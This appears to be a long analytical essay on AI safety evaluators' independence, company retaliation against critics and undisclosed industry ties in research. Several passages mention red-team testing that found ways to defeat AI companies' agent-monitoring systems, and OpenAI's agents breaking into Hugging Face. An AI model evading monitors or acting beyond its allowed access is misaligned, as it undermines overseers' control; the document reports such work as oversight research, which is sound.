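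METR's review of Anthropic's August report shows more clearly why access can matter. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its work considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR could also read the private version. Brinsa reports that in it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

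Since 1.97 is less than two, the public statement could be accurate and still mislead readers. Only someone who had seen the private figures could have pointed this out. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

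In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research also found several ways to defeat the monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the faults that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

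These cases are evidence that evaluators do not inevitably stop criticizing a company once it gives them access. They do not test the hardest situation, though, because in both disputes over Anthropic's reports, METR agreed with the company that the overall risk was low. It would face much more pressure if it concluded that a model Anthropic was already using, and hoped to sell, was too dangerous to keep running.

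### Whether METR can be a check on Anthropic

Gyges published the essay against METR's role in September 2026, before the study of Anthropic's research appeared. Gyges mainly objects to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors. Bank supervisors work for the government and a bank cannot make them leave, whereas METR does not work for any government and Anthropic can end its access. Gyges is right that this makes METR much less powerful than a regulator. METR can inform the public about what Anthropic is doing, but it cannot order Anthropic to stop.

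Gyges also argues that METR is far too small, with about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models. Anthropic employs thousands of people, and even if it employed only 3,000, METR's six embedded staff would be one for every 500 employees. This is a strong objection to Amodei's original proposal, which would have evaluators continuously check a company's commitments, incidents and training, but a weaker objection to a study of one question. Two and a half people can learn a lot from 15 interviews and good internal data, though they could easily miss something that nobody mentioned to them.

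METR refuses cash from AI companies, but this does not satisfy Gyges, because METR accepts tokens that Gyges believes are worth millions of dollars. METR confirms that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Free tokens save METR money, but it could not easily test a company's models without using them, and it doesn't depend on a single supplier.

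The essay's argument about donors is more speculative. METR received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. That programme had received money from Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects there was an understanding that RAND would pass the money to METR, but admits to having no proof. If the $10 million was part of the roughly $71 million that METR raised in the six months to August 2026, it was about a seventh of the total. This funding tie is worth disclosing, but it is not enough to show that Anthropic's investors control METR.

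METR's social ties to Anthropic's staff are harder to manage than money, because METR can turn down a payment but cannot easily stop its staff from having friends in a small profession. METR has responded by disclosing conflicts and having someone else check the work. For example, one member of the team that studied Anthropic's research had discussed a job with the company, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. This approach handles a single job offer reasonably well, but it is less effective for friendships because the reviewer comes from the same organisation and may know the same people.

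Apollo also relies heavily on its right to disclose the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. Under that agreement, OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. This rule could be hard to enforce, because unfavourable findings often rest on confidential evidence, and OpenAI may redact that evidence.

Neither organisation can secure its access through disclosure. METR says that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Its other funders and the other companies it works with would help it survive a break with Anthropic, and Anthropic would look bad if it expelled an evaluator it had publicly promised to admit. Expulsion may therefore be less likely than smaller restrictions that attract little attention, such as refusing a data request or cancelling part of a study.

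## What happens to members and partners who criticise the sponsor

A company that can withdraw access, money or a job may rarely need to. Other people see what happens to the first person who objects, and some decide that objecting isn't worth the risk.

A company that punishes few critics may be tolerant, or its members may be too frightened to criticise it. Suppose 100 members of a programme have each found a fault in the company's product, and each would lose benefits worth $20,000 if removed. If they think a public critic has a 10% chance of removal, publishing has an expected cost of $2,000. Perhaps 40 publish anyway, and the company removes four of them. If the members put the chance at 50%, the expected cost rises to $10,000. Perhaps only four then publish, and the company removes two. The number of removals has halved, but published criticism has fallen by 90%.

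A company can discourage criticism without intending to, because members act on how they believe it will respond. They may also worry about harming colleagues who share their sponsor.

Critics also have different obligations to their sponsors. A member of a test programme must keep to the terms she accepted. A grantee usually works for another organisation, which may worry about its own income. An employee has a duty to protect confidential information, so a company can have good reason to dismiss someone who shares it.

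### Artists who tested Sora

Before OpenAI released its video generator Sora, it offered about 300 artists free, unlimited access. On 26 November 2024, some of them let the public use Sora through a page on Hugging Face. Fortune (2024) reported that they were protesting against what they saw as exploitation. In *Dear Corporate AI Overlords*, Elwes, Akten and colleagues complained that OpenAI was using artists' unpaid work to improve Sora and to persuade the public that it was useful for art. They also objected that OpenAI had to approve every video before an artist could share it.

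After three hours, OpenAI temporarily closed early access for all the artists, including those who had not protested. OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary and that nobody had to provide feedback, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Artists Stick It to ‘AI Overlords’ and Leak OpenAI’s Sora Video Generator*. It promised to keep supporting artists through grants and events, but did not mention the approval rule.

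Elwes (2024), in *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction*, wrote that the protesters had chosen to give up their access and any place in OpenAI's future schemes. They evidently expected to lose both, but they had also let strangers use an unreleased product to make 217 videos, which almost any company would have stopped. Their expectation therefore doesn't show that OpenAI would have excluded them for criticism alone. An artist who published the letter but kept the tool private would have been a better test of whether OpenAI tolerates criticism.

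The approval rule may have affected what the public learned about Sora more than the closure did. If OpenAI approved only flattering videos, people would get too good an impression of the product without OpenAI having to expel anyone. But the artists' complaint was about videos, and does not show that they needed approval to express an opinion.

### New America and Google

New America, a think tank in Washington, received money from Google and employed Barry Lynn, a critic of the company. Lynn ran the think tank's Open Markets programme, which studied the power of large companies. The Intercept (2017) reported that New America had received a total of $21 million from Google and the family foundation of Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company.

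In 2016 Lynn's team organised a conference on monopolies with Senator Elizabeth Warren as the main speaker. Anne-Marie Slaughter, New America's chief executive, was then trying to expand its relationship with Google. According to The Intercept, she asked Lynn why nobody had alerted Google or his own colleagues to the event. Lynn answered that he had told colleagues and invited another team to co-sponsor it, and that warning outside companies was not standard practice. *Has the New America Foundation Lost its Way?* (Cohen, 2018) quotes Slaughter's response: "Just THINK how you are imperiling funding for others."

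The final dispute began in June 2017, when the European Union fined Google $2.7 billion for breaking competition law. Lynn published a 150-word statement praising the fine. The New York Times reported that Schmidt complained to Slaughter. The statement disappeared from New America's website and returned a few hours later. The Times also reported that news of Schmidt's displeasure spread through the organisation of more than 200 people, and that some feared Google would stop funding it. Benton Institute's *Google Critic Ousted From New America* reproduces part of the Times' account.

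A couple of days later Slaughter told Lynn that his programme, with its eight full-time employees, would have to leave. She gave him two months to make it independent and proposed that neither side disparage the other. Lynn took the story to the Times, and New America dismissed him on the day it appeared.

New America (2017) called the implication that Google had lobbied for the team's removal "absolutely false". It said it removed the team because Lynn had repeatedly refused to meet its standards of openness and collegiality. Lynn's emails show that he thought the real reason was Google's reaction to his statement.

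These explanations overlap more than either side acknowledged. Much of Slaughter's complaint was that Lynn had not given enough notice of work that could affect other programmes. Such work could do so by offending a donor. She later told staff that "basic courtesy" requires warning funders of bad news. Even if Google never asked for Lynn's removal, a custom like this makes it harder to criticise a donor than a company that gives nothing.

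Lynn's team continued as the independent Open Markets Institute and remained critical of Google. New America began publishing the size and purpose of each donation, but did not adopt a formal policy on whether staff should warn donors. Several fellows eventually left.

### OpenAI's terms for people who left

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. The agreement also barred them from acknowledging that it existed (Piper, quoted in Willison 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. For many employees that equity was probably worth millions of dollars.

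Sam Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He said he had not known about the provision allowing this, and that it should never have existed. Gizmodo reported that documents leaked to Vox, signed by Altman and other executives, suggested he had known.

Even if Altman was right that OpenAI never enforced the provision, the threat could still have deterred criticism. A former employee with $2 million in equity who saw only a 1% chance of enforcement would face an expected loss of $20,000 for publishing a critical article. She also couldn't explain her silence, so people might assume she had no complaints.

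OpenAI apologised within days, promised not to cancel any vested equity and removed the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI also released former employees from the clauses they had already signed, unless they were mutual.

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Fortune (2025) reports that one of them, Todor Markov, accused Altman of lying to employees about his knowledge of the company's practices. Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor, which gave him less reason to fear OpenAI but also a conflict of interest. The brief shows that former employees could criticise OpenAI in public after the change, but not how many would have done so under the old terms.

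### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, none of whom had been campaigning against the company. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Mikita Balesni worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the break-in and, with other companies, on keeping it possible to monitor AI models. Jasmine Wang managed programmes for the safety team.

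News of the dismissals broke on 1 October, about a month after METR published its report on the break-in. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the information had gone to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI did not publicly name METR. That connection comes from Korbak, who wrote that talking to METR was his job. He said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but would not put this in writing.

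Forlini (2026) reports the others' differing accounts in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believed the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's commercial interests. In their joint letter, they said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also denied leaking concerns to The Information about how well OpenAI could monitor its new model, Astra.

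OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company denied the dismissals were "about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune that there had been a pattern of misconduct but did not describe the violations.

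Two weeks later, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of the researchers had been using Signal, a messaging app OpenAI had not approved, to exchange disappearing messages with the outside safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. OpenAI said this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

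OpenAI's concern was reasonable, because disappearing messages would make it hard to check what its employees had disclosed. But people also use them for ordinary privacy, and using them does not by itself show that anyone shared a secret. Outsiders would need to see the policies, the messages and the investigation's findings to tell whether OpenAI enforced a fair rule or used it against people whose work had become inconvenient. An independent body could examine that evidence without making it public.

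The dismissals could discourage other employees even if they were justified. The three said that OpenAI's communications about them had made current staff "afraid to speak". This matters to embedded evaluators, who rely partly on employees to tell them what they are missing. An employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong cannot easily tell which conversations with METR are safe, so she may avoid even permitted ones. OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty by publishing examples of what staff may share.

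The researchers also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR. OpenAI did not end that work, and in November it announced METR as one of four embedded assessors.

OpenAI had been in a similar dispute before. *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* (Woo and Palazzolo, 2024) reported that the company had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on safety. Woo and Palazzolo could not establish what information the two had allegedly leaked.

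### Critics with no sponsor

Companies have also acted against researchers they never invited or paid. New York University's Ad Observatory asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political advertisements Facebook showed them. In October 2020, Facebook demanded that the project stop this data collection. In August 2021, the company disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut them off from Facebook's own tools for studying advertisements.

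Facebook did not sue. It said it was protecting users' privacy and cited its obligations under an order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. A commission official publicly objected that the order did not bar Facebook from making exceptions for public-interest research.

In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had reported on hateful posts on the platform after Elon Musk bought the company. X alleged that the group had obtained data improperly and cost X tens of millions of dollars in advertising. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024 and concluded that X was trying to punish the group for its speech.

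Facebook and X objected to how their critics had obtained data, and OpenAI later objected to how its employees handled information. New America objected to Lynn's conduct. Such reasons may be sincere, and rules on privacy and confidentiality protect people. But a company may also enforce a sound rule only against people who embarrass it. A comparison with how it treats people who break the same rule without criticising it would show whether this is happening. If several OpenAI employees had used disappearing messages for work and only those close to METR had lost their jobs, the researchers' account would be much more plausible.

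### Whether insiders risk more

Insiders usually have more to lose from an ordinary decision by the company, while outsiders can face a rare but very expensive lawsuit.

| Critic | What the company can do | What this may cost the company |
|---|---|---|
| Member of a forum or test programme | End access, credits or invitations | Almost nothing, unless the member complains publicly |
| Grantee | Decline to renew a grant | Little, since it rarely has to give a reason |
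| Employee | End the job and its future pay | A lost colleague, bad publicity, perhaps a legal claim |
| Outsider with no tie | Close an account or sue | Little for closing an account; legal fees and possible defeat for suing |

Suppose a member sees a 20% chance of losing $5,000 in credits for criticising the company, while an outsider sees a 0.2% chance of spending $500,000 on lawyers. Both have an expected loss of $1,000. The outsider could be ruined, but X's case shows that a company that sues may have to defend its reasons to a judge, while one that lets someone's credits expire usually doesn't have to defend them to anyone.

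Criticism from insiders can also do the company more damage, because insiders know things that outsiders can only guess at. This gives the company a stronger reason to restrict them.

Insiders have some protection because AI researchers are in demand. Someone who loses a job at OpenAI may find another at a competitor, as Markov did after leaving. This helps less if the critic isn't a researcher, or if her criticism applies to the whole industry. The Sora artists could switch from one company's tool to free alternatives, but Lynn's eight colleagues needed a new organisation to pay their salaries.

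Insiders probably face retaliation more often than outside critics do, especially in forms too small to become news. But outsiders may suffer the worst financial losses, particularly if they have no university or legal fund to support them.

### Evidence of self-censorship

Self-censorship is harder to study than dismissals because people who keep quiet rarely say so in public. Longpre and colleagues described researchers who chose milder tests of AI models because they feared losing their accounts, but these informal reports do not show how common the practice was. The New America case is documented in more detail, though the critics involved studied technology companies before the current AI programmes existed.

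Even Lynn, New America's most prominent critic of Google, sometimes took donors' feelings into account. His emails show that Warren had first planned to give her speech at New America's annual conference, and that he discouraged this because it might make senior people uncomfortable. She gave a similar speech a month later at his own event. The criticism still appeared, but Lynn had moved it to a less awkward place before anyone punished him.

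Franklin Foer, a fellow at New America, wrote a book arguing that the technology industry threatened society. He told Cohen that New America stepped back as main host of his New York launch and asked for a more balanced panel. He later heard that its chief fundraiser had worried about Google's reaction. New America said people at the meeting remembered it differently, and pointed out that it had funded the book's writing and promoted it heavily. Foer published the book, so any pressure affected its reception more than its contents.

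After Lynn's departure from New America, the board hired a consultant, Jon Huggett, who spoke to nearly 40 people connected with the organisation. Most of the employees among them felt confident of its intellectual independence, and Lynn's departure was not seen as the result of pressure from a funder. But one told him, "We do stifle internal critics: Sometimes we fire them." Cohen's interviews with more than three dozen current and former staff gave a different impression. Many of them wanted anonymity because they feared retribution in Washington's small policy world.

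Huggett's results are evidence against the idea that donors controlled New America, but they may understate the problem because the board had hired him and some of the unhappiest people had already left. Cohen's interviews included people who had left, but those with complaints may have been keener to talk to a journalist. New America's severance agreements also included confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses, so some former employees may have been unable to speak to her freely.

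A list experiment would be a better survey because members could report self-censorship without anyone knowing who had done it. Researchers would give half the members of a programme four ordinary statements and ask how many are true of them, but not which ones. The other half would also see a fifth, such as "I have held back a criticism of the sponsor". If the first half report an average of 1.8 true statements and the second half 2.1, about 30% of members have probably held back a criticism.

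A list experiment needs many participants. If answers typically vary by about one statement from person to person, the margin of error would be about 28 percentage points with 100 people in each half of the sample, and about 4 points with 5,000 in each half. The method could therefore work in a very large access scheme, but not among a few dozen embedded evaluators. Studying them would require confidential interviews by someone the company had not hired.

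### Why known cases cannot give a rate

Most of the disputes described here involve OpenAI. OpenAI may treat critics worse than its competitors do, but it is also one of the most famous AI companies, and journalists follow its disputes closely. These cases became public because someone was willing to complain and had a story that newspapers wanted. If an ambassador criticised the sponsor in a talk and their place then quietly lapsed, the case would probably go unreported.

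Lists of disputes also leave out critics who suffered no obvious penalty. For example, METR criticised Anthropic's risk report in May 2026, and Anthropic still gave METR employee-like access five months later. A list of only satisfied partners would likewise leave out Lynn's case.

The share of critics who lose their places needs to be compared with the share of other members who do, because members also lose places for other reasons. Suppose a programme has 500 members, 40 of whom criticise the company in a year, and six of those 40 (15%) lose their places. If 69 of the other 460 members (15%) also lose theirs that year, there is no sign that criticism makes any difference. If only 23 of them (5%) do, critics are three times as likely to lose their places. If newspapers report only two of the six critics' cases, a reader who divides two by the full membership of 500 gets 0.4%, well below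 the 15% rate among critics.

To calculate these rates for a real programme, researchers would need the company's dated records of everyone it admitted, renewed, restricted or removed, and why. They would also need to collect members' public statements and have people who did not know the outcomes judge which were critical. The comparison should allow for how active each member was, since a company may drop a critic who has also stopped attending. Researchers should count small penalties, such as refused data requests, as well as expulsions.

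Even complete records of punishment would leave out people who never spoke up. One way to look for them is to compare members' criticism before and after a well-known dismissal, then compare that change with the change over the same months at a company where nothing similar happened. If OpenAI recorded how many safety concerns its employees raised each month, it could do part of this comparison for October 2026. A fall in reports would fit the dismissed researchers' warning, but it could also mean that employees had found fewer problems or had started taking them to outside evaluators.

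## How many ties between researchers and companies go undisclosed

Readers can allow for a researcher's dependence on a company only if they know about it. If they do, they might treat her reassuring findings more cautiously, or look for an independent study of the same question, without thinking she is dishonest.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a product is harmful. If it is safe, any study has a 90% chance of reporting no harm. If it is harmful, an independent study has a 20% chance of missing the harm, and a study with company ties has a 50% chance. After a study reports no harm, the reader should put the chance of harm at 18% if the study is independent and 36% if it has company ties. If half of all studies have ties and she can't tell which, she should put it at 28% in either case. She then trusts the tied studies too much and the independent ones too little, so undisclosed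 ties also reduce the credibility of independent researchers.

Readers can't adjust for ties they don't know about, but disclosure doesn't guarantee that they'll adjust by the right amount. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) cites work by Cain and colleagues showing that people often discount a biased expert's claims too little, and that disclosure sometimes makes them trust the expert more. Abdalla and Abdalla would rather end or severely limit financial ties than rely on researchers to declare them.

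### Social media research in leading journals

The most detailed count of undisclosed ties concerns research on social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. The researchers looked for any year in which an author had worked for Meta, X, Google (which owns YouTube) or Microsoft (which owns LinkedIn), received money from them, or collaborated with their employees. They searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scientific publications, and the companies' announcements of grants and fellowships, then checked every funding and employment tie by hand.

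They counted a tie as disclosable if it fell within the period covered by the journal's competing-interest rules, which was three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*. A Meta grant from four and a half years earlier would count for a paper in *Science* but not for one in *Nature*.

| What the researchers looked for | Share of the 295 papers |
|---|---|
| An author employed in the industry | 8% |
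| A declared competing interest | 13% |
| A tie mentioned anywhere in the paper | 20% |
| A disclosable tie, including those found only in public records | 49% |

About six in ten of the papers with ties therefore gave readers no sign of them. In 227 papers, the authors stated that they had no competing interests, but the researchers found disclosable ties in about 95 of these (42%). They found no clear evidence that disclosure had improved over time.

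Only 21% of the authors had a disclosable tie, which is compatible with ties in half of the papers because most papers have several authors. If ties were spread at random, 51% of papers with three authors would include someone with a tie.

A small group of authors had most of the contact with companies. The researchers measured this contact in company-years, so an author who worked with both Meta and Google for three years would have six. The top 10% of authors held 79% of all company-years, an average of about ten each, while the other 90% averaged less than four months. One author had 33 company-years. Authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had a disclosable tie, so an editor looking for an experienced but independent reviewer would have few choices.

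The researchers also identified 80 academics who had handled 167 of the papers as editors, and 34% of these editors had a disclosable tie. None of the published papers mentioned these ties. Editors with industry ties handled work by their own recent co-authors in 11% of cases, while the researchers found no such cases among editors without ties.

### How the researchers reached 80%

Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the 295 papers had an industry tie through an author, an editor or a reviewer. They knew of a tie through an author or editor for 194 papers (66%). For the other 101, they had to estimate how many had a reviewer with a tie, because most reviewers are anonymous. Eighty-two reviewers, across 49 papers, had agreed to let the journals name them, and 29.9% of them had a recent tie.

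The researchers assumed that each of the 101 papers had two reviewers, and that anonymous reviewers were as likely to have ties as named ones. If the two reviewers' ties are independent, the chance that at least one has a tie is 51% (1 − 0.701 × 0.701). That adds about 51 papers to the 194, bringing the total to 83%. The study's estimate is slightly lower, at 79.9% (range 74% to 85%), so its calculation must differ in some detail.

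Reviewers who agree to be named may not be typical. Perhaps those with company ties are more reluctant to be named, or perhaps well-known researchers, who have more ties, are more willing. The same calculation shows how much this matters.

| Share of anonymous reviewers with a tie | Papers with a tie at some stage |
|---|---|
| None | 66% |
| 10% | 72% |
| 21%, the same as authors | 79% |
| 29.9%, the same as named reviewers | 83% |

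Even if no anonymous reviewer had a tie, two-thirds of the papers would still have one. The result depends more on what counts as a tie than on the anonymous reviewers. A paper by entirely independent authors is included in the 80% if one of its reviewers wrote an article with a Microsoft employee three years earlier. The figure therefore estimates the share of papers that someone with a company connection wrote or assessed, not the share that companies influenced.

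### How convincing the count is

Past collaboration was the most common kind of tie, followed by funding, while employment was fairly rare. Many academics would not consider an old paper co-written with a Google employee a competing interest. In their 2025 paper on industry influence, Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledged that authors differ over whether to declare past funding, special access to data and collaboration.

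This disagreement doesn't seem to explain the missing disclosures. If it did, the undisclosed ties would mostly be collaborations, but the mix of collaboration, funding and employment was similar in papers that disclosed a tie and papers that did not. The 49% figure would be lower if collaborations didn't count as ties, but undisclosed funding would still be a reason for concern.

The study may also miss many ties. The researchers checked the editors' CVs and found that public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. The records also leave out many gifts, shares and consulting jobs. These gaps may affect the headline figures less than this suggests, because much of the missing money could have gone to people the researchers had already counted as having ties.

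In 2025, before they published the count, the researchers argued that journals might need to audit past papers for undisclosed interests and could punish authors with mandatory retraction. People with that view may be inclined to define ties broadly. The researchers used public sources but have not released their dataset or code, because either would identify individuals, so a sceptic would have to rebuild the count to check it. They described their own connections in unusual detail. For example, Google and Meta had paid for accommodation at conferences that some of them attended, and Microsoft had given money and computing credits to a research centre to which two of them belong.

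Papers with disclosable ties received about twice as much attention, on average, as papers without them. Other academics cited them more often, and they appeared more in the news, in policy documents and on social media. The researchers do not know why. Company cooperation may allow larger experiments, as in the 2020 election study. Companies may also publicise work they have supported or choose researchers who are already famous.

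It is just as unclear whether industry ties influence which subjects researchers choose. The researchers sorted the papers into five groups by the sources they cited. Papers on how people share misinformation had more industry ties than expected, and papers on platform dynamics, including how networks are structured, had fewer. The other three groups, on mental health, political behaviour and social networks, were close to the average. This pattern would fit companies wanting scientists to study users' choices instead of platform design. It could equally come from industrial selection, with companies supporting people who already studied misinformation. Research on networks may also need less help from companies, since some of it relies on mathematical models.

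Misinformation papers had more industry ties than papers on platform dynamics but received half as many citations each. There were nearly twice as many misinformation papers, so the two groups had similar total citations. If companies drew more attention to misinformation research, they may have done so by increasing the number of papers.

The study did not compare what tied and independent papers concluded, so a tied paper might still be harshly critical of Meta. The count is strong evidence that readers of leading journals often cannot see researchers' connections to companies, but it doesn't measure whether those connections softened anyone's criticism.

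### Undisclosed payments in medicine

Medical researchers can measure non-disclosure more directly, by comparing what American doctors declare with the company payments listed in Open Payments. *A cross-sectional examination of conflict-of-interest disclosures of physician-authors* (2022) did this for clinical trials published in 2017 in two of the most influential medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*. Mesa, in *Most Medical Papers Didn’t Disclose Industry Payments*, reports that the analysis covered 31 trial reports from each journal and 118 authors. Companies had paid 106 of them a total of $7.48 million, and 81% of those 106 had payments that they did not disclose.

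Some of these omissions were trivial, since the smallest total that any paid author received was $6.36. Researchers who set a higher threshold, or count only payments related to the paper's subject, get different results. *Extent, transparency and impact of industry funding for pelvic mesh research* counted doctors who had studied a surgical implant and received more than $100. *Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations* looked for significant payments to presenters at surgeons' meetings. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies Evaluating Biologics and Biosimilars* used the narrowest definition, including only payments relevant to the bowel-disease drugs its authors were studying.

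| Group | Payments counted | People with such payments | Share who left out some or all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of trials in two leading journals | Any | 106 | 81% |
| Authors of pelvic mesh studies | More than $100 in total | 149 | At least 81% |
| Presenters at surgeons' meetings, 2023–24 | Significant | 165 | At least 50% |
| Authors of studies of bowel-disease drugs | Relevant to the study | 116 | 23% |

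The lowest figure suggests that many doctors declare the payments they consider relevant, and that much of the 81% may reflect disagreement about what is worth mentioning. But small payments that doctors forgot can't explain every omission. KFF Health News' *Financial Ties That Bind* reports that nearly two-thirds of the 100 doctors who received the most money from ten medical device makers failed to disclose a conflict of interest in papers published in 2016.

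A study can also understate the rate of non-disclosure by counting people who had nothing to disclose. The study of surgeons' meetings reports a rate of 12%, because it divides the 82 presenters who did not disclose significant payments by all 683 presenters it examined. Only 165 of them had received significant payments, and about half of those did not disclose them. A study of AI could easily make the same mistake by dividing the number of researchers who failed to disclose a company grant by the number of people who write about AI.

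*Conflicts of interest of editors of medical journals* (Haque, Minhajuddin and colleagues, 2018) found that companies had made payments to 320 of the 703 doctors (46%) who edited 60 influential American journals. This figure isn't comparable with the 34% for editors of social media papers, because it includes any payment listed in Open Payments, while the 34% covers only funding, jobs and collaboration.

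### What researchers know about AI

The closest large count in AI is *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025), which covers 58,687 papers on language technology, the field that produced ChatGPT and Claude. At least one author had a company affiliation in 27.65% of all the papers and in more than a third of those from 2024. Over the whole period, the share was highest at EMNLP, one of the field's main conferences, at 35%, compared with 18% at smaller workshops.

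Bosten and Kleinberg treat any company affiliation as a conflict of interest, but they took the affiliations from the papers themselves, so they counted only ties that readers could already see. A professor who had received $500,000 from Google but listed only her university would count as having no conflict. The true share of papers with ties is probably much higher. In the social media study, 8% of papers had an author employed in the industry, but six times as many had a disclosable tie. The same ratio may not hold for language technology, where company researchers publish far more.

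Authors in this field also had less of a duty to disclose other ties. Bosten and Kleinberg found that the code of ethics of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main conferences, did not require a statement of conflicts of interest. Some other computing conferences do have rules. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, required detailed funding statements in 2023, according to *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024). Authors had to leave these statements out of the version sent to reviewers, to keep their identities secret, so only later readers could take the funding into account.

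There appears to be no equivalent of the social media study for research on AI safety or AI policy. The closest is Abdalla and Abdalla's count of computer science professors. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding was known, 19 had received money directly from large technology companies. Counting jobs and funding during graduate study as well raises the number to 32. Many of these ties would be too old for a journal to require disclosure. Abdalla and Abdalla could not find funding information for another 16 professors.

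Abdalla and Abdalla also found that 10 of 17 commentaries on AI's social effects in *Nature* and *Science* had an author with a past or present financial tie to one of these companies. Gnewuch and Ruas quote this result as 59% for papers on AI ethics, but it is based on only 17 articles. Abdalla and Abdalla did not check whether the commentaries' authors had disclosed their ties.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) criticised a 2024 article by 17 researchers who wanted strong evidence of risk before governments adopted far-reaching AI rules. Five of the 17 had company affiliations that the article did not list. They included a vice president at Meta and founders of several AI businesses. The omission mattered because they were giving advice on how to regulate companies like their own. A later version stated that several authors had "unlisted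 affiliations", without naming them. Casper and colleagues had a reason to examine the authors closely because they disagreed with the article's argument, and one article cannot show how common the problem is.

In July 2026 a UN scientific panel of 40 experts published a preliminary report on AI. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, point out that the report named the panel's funders but included no declarations of the members' interests. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. Tucker and colleagues say the omission is not evidence that anyone has captured the panel. Two months later, Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had helped finance OpenAI and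 Anthropic.

Some AI researchers already disclose much more than this. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes a completed checklist covering funding, jobs, shares, relatives who work for AI companies, and free computing or access to models. The authors report that one of them works for a bank, that a Swiss public grant paid about $70 for their use of commercial models, and that no AI company supported the work. A checklist like this would reveal API credits, which a search of job titles and grant announcements could easily miss.

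Repeating the social media study for AI safety would be feasible but harder. Researchers could collect papers and policy reports from a few years, then check the authors' names against companies' announced grants, past fellows and former employees. Some former fellows would be easy to find through their publications. Free credits, early access and invitations to private events leave fewer public traces. Many safety researchers also publish on websites with no rules on competing interests, so anyone repeating the study would first have to decide which ties authors should have disclosed.

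### Ambassadors and other endorsers

People who promote a product have clearer duties than most researchers. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission expects endorsers to disclose any connection with the seller that could affect how much weight people give the endorsement, unless the audience would already expect it. Its Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023, mention free products and early access as well as payment. A benefit can count even if the company did not ask for an endorsement in return. The disclosure must be hard to miss, and companies should tell endorsers the rules and check that they follow them.

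A student with a $3,600 stipend from Anthropic who recommends Claude on Instagram should therefore say that the company pays her. An unpaid community ambassador who recommends Claude to other developers may also need to mention her free credits. At an event that Anthropic openly sponsors, the audience may already understand the connection.

These rules cover advertising, so they do little to reveal critics' ties to companies. An ambassador who notices a fault in Claude and keeps quiet has made no endorsement, so has nothing to disclose. The rules also don't normally apply to a professor who receives a company's money and then writes a scientific paper or advises a government on AI, although her opinion may have far more influence than a student's post.

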